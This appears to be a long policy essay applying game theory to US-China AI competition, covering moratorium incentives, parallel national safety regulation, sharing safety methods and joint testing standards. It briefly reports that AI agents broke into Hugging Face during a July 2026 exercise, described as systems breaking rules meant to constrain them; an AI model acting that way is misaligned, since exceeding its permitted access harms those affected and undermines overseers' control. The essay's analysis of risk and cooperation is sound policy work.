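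The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The affiliation matters mainly for the choice of assumptions, since readers can check the algebra themselves. According to the paper, the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

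### Slowing to the speed of safety research

States can keep adjusting how fast they develop AI as they watch each other, and safety research advances in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh build both features into a model of two firms that develop AI. Each firm picks a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance per year of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm *races* when it develops at full speed and *paces* when it advances with the threshold, at speed *g*.

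A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, where α is larger than β. Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, all invented figures. If both firms race, profits grow by α − β, or 4 percent a year. If both pace, they grow half as fast. Joint pacing therefore costs each firm two percentage points of growth a year, and it is worth the price if

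hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02

This is a 2 percent chance of disaster a year. The calculation assumes the hazard is constant above the threshold. Where the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

When the hazard is below 2 percent, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not, since either firm could do better by breaking away. From 2 percent upwards, joint pacing is an equilibrium, but joint racing remains one too until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, which here is 5 percent. Between 2 and 5 percent, two firms that both prefer pacing can therefore stay stuck in a race.

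The gap between the two cutoffs comes from the rival's response. When both firms slow down, each loses growth of its own but also suffers less from the other's advances. A firm that slows alone gets no such relief, so its net loss is five percentage points of growth instead of two. Slowing alone may not improve safety either, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm. If the two are level and one slows down, the other keeps advancing at the same rate and the hazard is no lower. A firm with a lead can lower the hazard, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's simulations, a leader that slows down and then has to resume racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it never slows. Above the higher cutoff, the hazard is bad enough that a leader prefers to slow down even for a temporary reduction.

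Within the middle range, firms can keep each other to an agreed pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its most capable systems for a time.

If faster safety research raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up much less speed, so the cutoffs fall from 2 and 5 percent to 0.8 and 2 percent. A government could therefore make its rival more willing to show restraint by advancing safety research that both can use.

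But delay weakens the case. Suppose the two firms are level but already above the threshold, the hazard is 3 percent and they discount future profits at 5 percent a year. They would stop and wait for safety research to catch up only if that took less than about 6.4 years. If it took longer, they would keep racing and accept the danger, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

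More intense rivalry gives the firms more reason to want a joint slowdown but no more reason to slow down alone. The ratio β/α resembles the rivalry coefficient ψ, since it compares what a firm loses from its rival's advances with what it gains from its own. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.08, the firms gain little by advancing together, so the cutoff for joint pacing falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. The cutoff for slowing down alone stays at 5 percent.

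Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, and suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to rival states. In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. Governments presumably would count it. But the model also leaves out the possibility that some level of AI would give its owner lasting dominance. If such a level existed, a state that broke the agreement might reach it before the other could carry out its threat to race, and the threat would no longer deter either state from breaking away.

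### When the prize makes the danger worse

A sceptic can accept the mathematics but reply that *C*, which compares the disaster with the prize, must be small because dominance is worth so much. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the disaster grows with the prize. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner overwhelm a nuclear-armed military. But a state that lost control of such a system would then face something stronger than its own armed forces.

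Some argue that the conditions that would give one state a decisive advantage also make disaster more likely. If capability rose gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene in time, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap. Such a leap leaves developers very little time to find methods of control that work on the new system.

A race could also lead to war, because a rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack the project first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to escape this danger. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety, which is a problem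 for any state that hopes to win first and be careful afterwards.

According to the paper, a danger to everybody may not be enough to stop a selfish state. In its example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it regards as equally bad. It builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build.

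Katzke and Futerman believe that the combined dangers of a race are large enough to change this calculation. In their example of a stag hunt, each state gets 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. A state should then hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Two situations can both be stag hunts yet require very different amounts of trust, as the gap between 11 and 90 percent shows. Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be "far from perfect" is persuasive only if the advantage of mutual restraint is really as large as in their example.

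Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the stag hunt in stages in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from the payoffs that they attribute to supporters of racing and revise them as their argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
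| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The paper notes that only the order of the numbers matters. It lists several dangers that a race would increase, including misuse of AI that works exactly as its owner intends and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Better technical control would not remove either danger. The paper also answers the argument that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Legislation and diplomacy take time too, and faster AI may do little to speed them up.

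They argue that dominance may require a very large lead, and that a rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the project before the lead grew that large. They concede that much better security, or AI that rapidly improves itself, might make such a lead possible.

Warnings about an AI race often leave out a point the table shows: making the race more dangerous for both sides, as in the second row, leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact. A state still gets 4 by racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. The game changes only if mutual restraint becomes better than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for this by questioning the prize for winning and adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, but sceptics doubt that those benefits are available. They do not use the more direct argument that a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. In the worked example, the lone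 racer's 15 percent risk of doing so turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar view from a different starting point. It models the race in several ways, then adds accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

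Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judge that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the probability *p* that an American government assigns to Chinese restraint should be well above zero. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both papers, so the later judgement is hardly independent support for the earlier one.

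### Two governments, two estimates

The main objection to these arguments is that governments act on the danger they perceive. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They see one advantage in this, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to go to war to stop it. But such a government also has little reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective fact, the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

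The worked example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose one state has a *C* of 3 and its rival has a *C* of 2. The rival gets 0.55 by racing alone and 0.5 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever the other state does. The more fearful state knows this and races too, because its *C* is below 3.75. The chance of disaster is then 25 percent, even though the more fearful state would have held back if its rival had shared its fear. If the more fearful state had a *C* of 4, it would hold back while its rival raced. Roussel and colleagues call this pattern Subversion, and here it arises without either state having a lead.

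Two governments can also agree on how terrible a disaster would be but disagree about how likely it is. Suppose both have a *C* of 3, but one believes the risks are a third as large, 5 percent if one state races and about 8 percent if both do. For that government, the game becomes a stag hunt only at a *C* of 9, and restraint against a racing rival makes sense only above 13.75. At a *C* of 3, it therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma while its rival faces a stag hunt.

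Each government must therefore estimate its rival's fear as well as the danger itself. At a *C* of 3, a state can tolerate up to a 57 percent chance that its rival is a sceptic who will race regardless, provided that a rival who shared its fear would certainly hold back. But a sceptic has an incentive to pretend to be afraid. With a *C* of 2, it gets 0.55 if it persuades the other side to hold back while it races, and −0.125 if both race. This makes speeches about the dangers of AI poor evidence of what a rival will do, and a government would want evidence that is harder to fake.

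### Whether the fear is growing

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising and a moratorium may be closer to serving states' interests than people assume. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. More than 30,000 people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In polls, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it threatened humanity's future. Governments responded with an American executive order on AI safety, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain and a network of safety institutes.

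This is good evidence that people began to take the danger more seriously in 2023. It is much weaker evidence that concern kept rising, because showing that would require asking the same kinds of people the same questions over several years. The polls that Roussel and colleagues describe are largely American, and a government may not share its citizens' fears or act on them. Political attention can also fade. President Trump, for example, revoked the executive order in January 2025. A safety institute shows that a government thinks testing is worth paying for, but not that it would give up a lead.

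More recent evidence from the AI industry is stronger. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also cite an open letter from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. These people see the systems before anyone else, and slowing down could cost them money. Critics reply that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead, so the industry's support is partly self-interested.

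The leaders who would have to order restraint sound different. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. Trump may be more worried in private, but Chinese officials have to rely on his public words when they judge how much restraint to expect from the United States. China's AI Safety Governance Framework reflects experts' worries about losing control of AI, but it is a poor guide to how the country's leaders would weigh that danger against falling behind.

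Growing fear of disaster would not make restraint more attractive if the perceived value of victory grew just as fast. *C* is a ratio, so it does not change if a government comes to think that disaster would be twice as bad and victory twice as valuable. The same event can raise both estimates. Rendall and colleagues use the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 to give officials a concrete case of systems breaking the rules meant to constrain them. A defence ministry could see in the same attack how useful such agents would be against an enemy.

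## The case for each state acting on safety by itself

A government can regulate its own laboratories even if it cannot tell how much its rival fears AI. Sheehan, who proposes "AI safety in parallel", thinks the United States and China probably cannot reach binding agreements with real force now. He thinks the choices that most affect safety will be made within each country, and he expects them to follow from cold national self-interest and the political self-interest of whoever is in office.

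American policy gives him some support. The Trump administration has dismissed global governance of AI and rolled back much of its predecessor's work. But *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes how the administration kept the government's work on AI safety and standards while narrowing it to cybersecurity and alignment, where a catastrophe could damage national security. Although it had little interest in foreign partners, the administration kept the work it thought the country needed for itself.

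### When self-interest is enough

Suppose a test costs a state 1 and removes a 5 percent chance of an accident that would do 100 units of damage. The test saves 5 on average. If all the damage would fall at home, the state should run the test and needs no promise from anyone. If only 10 of the 100 would fall at home and the rest on its rival, the test saves the state just 0.5. It skips the test, although the two countries together would have been better off by 4. A selfish state tests only if

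chance of accident × damage at home > cost of the test

With these figures, at least 20 of the 100 has to fall at home before the test pays for itself.

Now suppose that both states have such a system, and that in each case 10 of the damage falls at home and 90 on the other. Each state's expected result is then:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | −1 | −5.5 |
| State skips the test | −0.5 | −5 |

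A state that tests alone loses 1 on the test and still faces an expected loss of 4.5 from its rival's system. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip the test and end up at −5, although both would be at −1 if they both tested. An agreement has to secure this gain of 4 for each state. Seeing what the rival does would not help, because a state that knew its rival was testing would still be 0.5 better off skipping its own test.

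Damage abroad can also hurt the state that caused it in other ways. If the injured country would retaliate with sanctions or cyberattacks that inflict a loss of 15, the responsible state's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 1.25, and the test becomes worth its price. This depends on the injured country finding out where the accident began.

A state may also skip a safety test because it underestimates the danger. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of 100 units of harm, all of it within the state's own borders, and the test would prevent it. Officials who put the chance at 0.5 percent would expect the test to prevent only 0.5 units of harm on average, instead of 5. Better evidence could persuade them to run the test without any agreement with other states.

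The same problem exists inside a country. A company that would bear only a small part of the damage from its model has little reason to pay for the test. Its government can order it to pay anyway, but no authority can give that order to two rival governments.

### What China does on its own account

China already imposes safety duties on its companies without a treaty. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people have had to assess the services' safety and file them with the authorities. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* sets out what the assessment must cover, and providers submit the assessment report with their filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national procedure, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the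 Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices. Applications must show users which filed model they use and its filing number.

These totals measure the system's reach better than its strictness. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that they do not count models or companies, and that the same rules require providers to respect "core socialist values" and keep out banned content. The safety requirements list 29 types of risk under illegal and unhealthy information. Nearly all the harm that the Chinese government sees in such content falls inside China, so the example implies that it would act alone.

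The filing rules exempt research and development, as well as business uses that do not serve the public directly. A company can therefore train a dangerous model and test it internally without filing it. Rules of this kind would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the break-in happened during an exercise, before anyone had offered the agents to the public as a service.

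Chinese institutions have begun to look at such dangers too. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released a revised set of safety tests with far more emphasis on the risks of the most advanced, or *frontier*, models. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter issue from the research group Concordia AI, calls it the most thorough revision of the tests so far. The national cybersecurity standards committee set up a working group on AI safety and later published a 90-page report on AI agents. The report maps 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

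Chinese research on AI safety has grown as well. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), also by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, many of them from just 11 groups. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia's later finding that monthly output rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese researchers did this work without any American concession in return, which is good evidence for Sheehan's view that a rival can have its own reasons to study the danger.

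It is weaker evidence about what Chinese companies do. Thorbecke also reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any model they released over the past year. An interview described in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, suggests one reason is that Chinese rules do not require developers to attack their own frontier models regularly in search of weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reports to the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes mainly represented China abroad and did not appear equipped to test frontier models.

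Officials may be holding back because they think the worst dangers are remote. A CAICT report of November 2025 accepted that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the danger medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. This is similar to the view of the state that puts the chance of an accident at 0.5 percent. The assessment may already be changing, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. But the regulator may not make companies spend money in response to such warnings. Sheehan and Singer (2025) studied an earlier version of China's AI safety framework in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, and found real concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, but weak measures against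 them.

### Seeing what the rival does

Talks in Sheehan's scheme let the two governments compare methods, and they also let each see what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume the rival has abandoned safety to win the race, which gives them a reason to do the same.

Sheehan's argument relies on each side having confidence in its rival's understanding of the dangers, not in its intentions. If a Chinese official says that China takes a danger very seriously and tests for it, the Americans cannot simply accept this. But they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, and analysts can combine that with what they know of its interests.

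In the previous section's stag hunt, one state would hold back only if it thought there was at least about a 43 percent chance that its rival would too. Talks that raised its estimate from 30 to 50 percent would change its choice, even without a signed agreement. Talks could also lower the estimate by revealing that the rival's developers were doing little safety work. What officials learn about the rival's tests is only indirect evidence of restraint, because a rival that tests carefully may still refuse to slow down.

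What each government can learn from talks also depends on whom the other sends. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent foreign ministry officials with no technical knowledge of AI. Those officials could have told the Americans little about Chinese testing. The same analyst said that sending technical experts would show that China was serious.

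Sheehan would walk away from any talks in which China offered more safety in return for access to American chips. He argues that safety is too hard and changes too quickly for a government to manage as a half-hearted concession. Thorbecke reports that, before the talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that AI safety could become another way to contain the country. Excluding chips from the negotiations might ease that fear a little, though it would also leave the export controls in place.

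This rule has a drawback that Sheehan does not discuss at length. In the example where most of the damage falls abroad, neither state wants to test for its own sake, so waiting until they sincerely want to means waiting indefinitely. The two states could still agree that each will test if the other does, without including chips in the deal. But that is a reciprocal agreement, which Sheehan treats as a bonus. He concedes that parallel action may prove insufficient as the technology develops.

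### Giving a rival the means to be safe

One state can sometimes get a rival to test without an agreement. The rival in the example skips its test because the test costs 1 and saves it only 0.5. If the other state gives it a ready-made test that costs 0.4 to run, the rival has a reason to use it. The giver then avoids an expected loss of 4.5, so it comes out ahead if the gift costs it less than that, even if it gets nothing in return.

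The best-known precedent is the *permissive action link* (PAL), a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone, including a rogue officer or a thief, from arming it without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech intended partly for the Soviets. He explained the idea and its purpose, but not how to build or defeat a lock.

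The United States had good selfish reasons to tell the Soviet Union about its nuclear weapon locks. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, and a lock would not make Soviet missiles more accurate or their warheads more powerful. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks, because they would have suffered the American retaliation and did not want a subordinate to be able to start a nuclear war. Those reasons made the idea easy to accept, but they also make it hard to say how much the American disclosure changed, since the Soviet Union might have developed its own locks anyway.

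Later attempts to share PALs were less successful. China showed interest in them in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration decided against sharing them, partly because it feared what Chinese scientists might learn about American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried about the security of Pakistan's arsenal and paid for other protective measures there, but again did not share PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

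Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, explains the difference by what each transfer required. A simple safety idea can be shared in a speech. More complicated devices need practical know-how, which experts pass on by working together, and that can bring them close to weapons secrets. They are more likely to manage this if they already know and trust one another. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier contact helped the Soviet case succeed, and that the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

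Years of civil nuclear cooperation between the United States and China evidently did not create enough trust to discuss weapons. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, recalls that scientific cooperation resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Los Alamos and the other American laboratories that design nuclear weapons began working with their Chinese counterparts only in the 1990s. That programme collapsed within a few years amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

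Three cases are too few to show how much contact matters. The United States gave the Soviet Union a simple idea but considered giving China and Pakistan something much more intrusive, so the Soviet transfer might have been easier even without earlier contact. American officials also feared that the locks would make Pakistan's arsenal more dangerous, and longer contact would not necessarily have removed that fear.

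RAND nevertheless recommends starting contact on AI now, before either government needs it in an emergency. Even meetings that only restate common ground could help experts get to know their counterparts. RAND considers incident reporting and risk management safer subjects to begin with than AI safety methods, some of which might strengthen a rival if shared. China would also have something to contribute on incident reporting. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to design it.

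Contact between rival states can also lapse. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington. When specialists met at the centre in July 2026, the dialogue was unofficial.

### Whether a safer rival is a bolder one

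RAND warns that safety methods could encourage China to use AI more widely and in more dangerous places, just as better brakes let a driver go faster. American officials had the same worry about locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Analysts generally believed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which made an unauthorised launch difficult. If locks gave its commanders enough confidence to keep complete weapons ready to fire, the overall risk might rise even though each weapon was safer.

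The total danger depends on the risk from each system and on how many systems are in use. Suppose a state gives its rival help with safety that halves the risk from each of the rival's systems. If the rival uses the same number of systems as before, the total danger from them falls by half. If it uses twice as many, the danger is unchanged, and if it uses three times as many, the danger rises by 50%. Even when the danger falls, the giver can still lose, because more reliable AI makes the rival a stronger competitor.

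How much the rival expands depends on what was holding it back. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to figures that ABC Color cites, so fear of accidents is evidently not keeping ordinary chatbots off the Chinese market. A shortage of chips may limit some uses, and a safety method would not remove that limit unless it also made models need fewer chips. In these cases, giving the rival a safety method should mostly reduce danger.

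The argument for giving a rival safety methods is much stronger for methods that expose a danger than for methods that make a weapon reliable enough to use. A commander may keep an autonomous weapon out of service because it is unreliable, and a technique that made it somewhat more reliable could bring it into use while it could still start a crisis. RAND lists this as one way helping China could backfire. By contrast, if a test shows that a model can help someone design a pathogen, the rival has a reason to delay the model or restrict access to it.

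## The case for joint technical standards

Two states can each test their own models carefully and still learn little from each other's results if their tests differ. Suppose an American laboratory finds that one model refused 97 percent of requests for help with a pathogen, and a Chinese laboratory reports 94 percent for another. Nobody can tell which model is safer unless both laboratories asked similar questions and counted refusals in the same way. Supporters of joint technical standards want the two governments to agree on the questions and the counting method. They can accept Sheehan's case for parallel action and still think that such action would work better if both states measured safety in the same way.

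A common measure should also need less policing than a limit, because a limit makes a state give up something it wants.

### Choosing whose measure to use

Suppose states A and B are in a battle of the sexes over whose test for dangerous behaviour to share. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
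| A uses B's test | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

If both states use A's test, B gets 2. It would get only 1 by going back to its own test, so it keeps using A's. The same is true of A if both use B's test. The states only have to decide which test to use.

The two states can still end up with different tests if each picks one without knowing what the other will pick. If B insists on its own test with probability *q*, A expects 3 − 2*q* from insisting on its own and 1 + *q* from giving way. These are equal when *q* is two thirds. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each insists two times in three, and they choose the same test only four times in nine. Each expects about 1.67, less than the 2 it would get if both used its rival's test.

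Agreement is harder when states care about relative gains. If A subtracts ψ times B's payoff from its own, B's test is worth 2 − 3ψ to A and no common test is worth 1 − ψ. Once ψ passes one half, A would rather have no common test than B's. If B likewise prefers no common test to A's, neither state's test is acceptable to both. A compromise worth 2.5 to each would again be better for both than no common test, for any ψ below one.

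The two states could reach such a compromise by writing a new test together, or by using one state's test for one danger and the other's for another. Li Yan (李) heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li argues that China is ahead in governing algorithms, synthetic content and AI agents, while the United States has experience of deploying frontier models safely and sharing information between companies and government. Li proposes only that they exchange best practices, but each could also adopt the other's definitions where the other has done more work.

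### How power settles the choice

The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that scholars of cooperation mostly asked how states could escape outcomes that were bad for everyone, and paid too little attention to disputes over which of several good agreements to adopt. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he found that such disputes were common in radio broadcasting, satellite imaging, the radio spectrum and telecommunications. Economists call the set of agreements in which no state can do better without another doing worse the *Pareto frontier*. If two agreements on the frontier give two states payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the states cannot choose between them by appealing to their common interest, and Krasner argued that power often determines the choice.

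He described three ways a state can use power: deciding who takes part, setting the rules (including who moves first), and changing the payoffs through threats and rewards. In the example, A could publicly commit to its own test before talks began. B would then get 2 by accepting A's test and 1 by refusing, so it would accept. A could also make itself less dependent on a deal. If enough other countries used A's test that having no agreement was worth 1.9 to A, A would lose only 0.1 by refusing B's test, while B would still lose 1 by refusing A's.

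Krasner found that powerful states did as they liked where they did not need anyone's consent, as in satellite imaging. But weaker states had some influence over the rules for the radio spectrum, because states could interfere with one another's signals.

AI safety looks like the radio spectrum in that developers in one country can undermine a common standard by ignoring it. The United States may have the better models, but a standard that China rejected would miss many of the models that people adapt and use. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that developers have built roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face from Chinese base models.

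After their summit in September 2026, the two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The disagreement did little harm because each government knew what the other meant, but it would matter more in a technical standard. VOA now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and a term that broad cannot identify the few systems that need extra testing.

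### When a standard stops enforcing itself

A common test loses its main advantage if running it becomes expensive and nobody can see whether a state has run it. Suppose both states adopt A's test, but running it properly delays new models and costs each state 0.6. A state that secretly skips the test saves that cost and still benefits from the rival's safer models. A state that tests while its rival skips pays the cost and gets nothing for it. The payoffs become:

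| | B runs the test | B secretly skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the test | 2.4, 1.4 | 0.4, 2 |
| A secretly skips it | 3, 0.4 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with 1.

If A could see at once that B had stopped testing, A would stop too. B would then keep testing, because its payoff would be 1.4 rather than 1. B would leave openly only if the cost of testing rose above 1, while A would stay until the cost reached 2. The state whose preferred test was rejected therefore has less reason to keep the agreement when it becomes burdensome, so a government that forces its own standard on a rival may make that standard less durable.

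A duty to reveal results can have the same effect as a delay. A government may be happy to report that its models passed, but reporting a failure could embarrass it or reveal a dangerous capability to its rival. The reports most useful to the rival are therefore the ones a government most wants to withhold. Schaefer expects that China would respond to a major AI incident much as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off rather than sharing what had happened. Her prediction complicates the comparison in the title of Yang (2026), *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Countries share an interest in early warning of a disease, but the country where an outbreak begins may suffer greatly for giving that warning.

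Chinese reactions in 2026 fit the distinction between measuring AI and limiting it. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government rejects calls to slow down because it sees them as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Chinese researchers were meanwhile asking for talks on terminology and evaluation. Political language can leave unclear which of the two is meant. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", which could mean a shared test or a ceiling on what companies may build.

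### Why a lasting standard is harder to agree

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their agreements, because a state that cheats loses years of future cooperation. But as James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), a long-lasting agreement also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will matter for years.

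The costly test shows both effects. Suppose the states expect their dealings to last *T* more years, with the same chance of ending in any year. If B skips the test, A notices after one year and stops testing for good. B gets 1.4*T* by testing honestly and 2 + (*T* − 1) by cheating. If *T* is 2, B does better by cheating (3 against 2.8). If *T* is 3, B does slightly better by testing honestly (4.2 against 4), and if *T* is 11, the advantage of honesty is larger (15.4 against 12).

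Before they sign anything, B can accept A's test now or hold out for a year in the hope that A will accept B's. Holding out costs B 0.4, the difference between 1.4 and the 1 it gets without an agreement. If A gives way, B gains an extra 1 in every later year. So B should hold out if

chance that A gives way > 0.4 / (*T* − 1)

That chance has to be above 20 percent when *T* is 3, but only above 4 percent when *T* is 11. A can make a similar calculation, and the two may spend years arguing over an agreement that both would have kept.

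Fear of a disaster can shorten the argument. If the danger of having no common test lowers the payoff from no agreement to 0.4, B loses 1 instead of 0.4 from a year's delay. With a *T* of 11, B should then hold out only if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that A will give way. This helps only if both governments see the danger. A government that doesn't will be more willing to wait, and it will tend to get the standard it wants.

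Governments could also agree to replace a standard after a year or two. Each would then have little reason to worry about being stuck with a rival's test, and AI changes so quickly that a test would need revising anyway. But they would have to agree on who revises it, which could cause a new dispute.

### What the proposals ask of a state

Liu Chong, who directs a research centre at CICIR, offers one of the more detailed Chinese proposals. CICIR has links to China's Ministry of State Security, so his article of 28 September 2026 is a better guide to official thinking than an ordinary academic's, though it is not policy. According to Báo Mới's summary, Liu thinks AI develops too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He proposes that the two countries track how the risks change and agree on matching levels of response.

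The two countries would first need shared definitions. Liu wants them to agree on how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to copy the other's AI policy or share model parameters or core technology.

A state could accept the definitions of dangerous autonomy and of an incident without changing what its companies do. The definition of when to stop training is much closer to a limit, because it achieves nothing unless somebody stops, and a government that had agreed to it would face pressure to order a halt whenever a model met the definition. Liu also calls on American companies to disclose more, since most leading American models are closed and outsiders struggle to assess them. That would be a bigger concession for the American side than for the Chinese side,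 so he is bargaining over terms as well as asking for clarity.

Other Chinese proposals are more modest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* lists her alternatives: exchanges on how to evaluate models, talks about terminology and risk frameworks, ways to communicate about incidents, and joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies. A parallel exercise would require very little, since each government could give its own officials the same imaginary emergency and the two could compare notes afterwards on when they would have called the other side.

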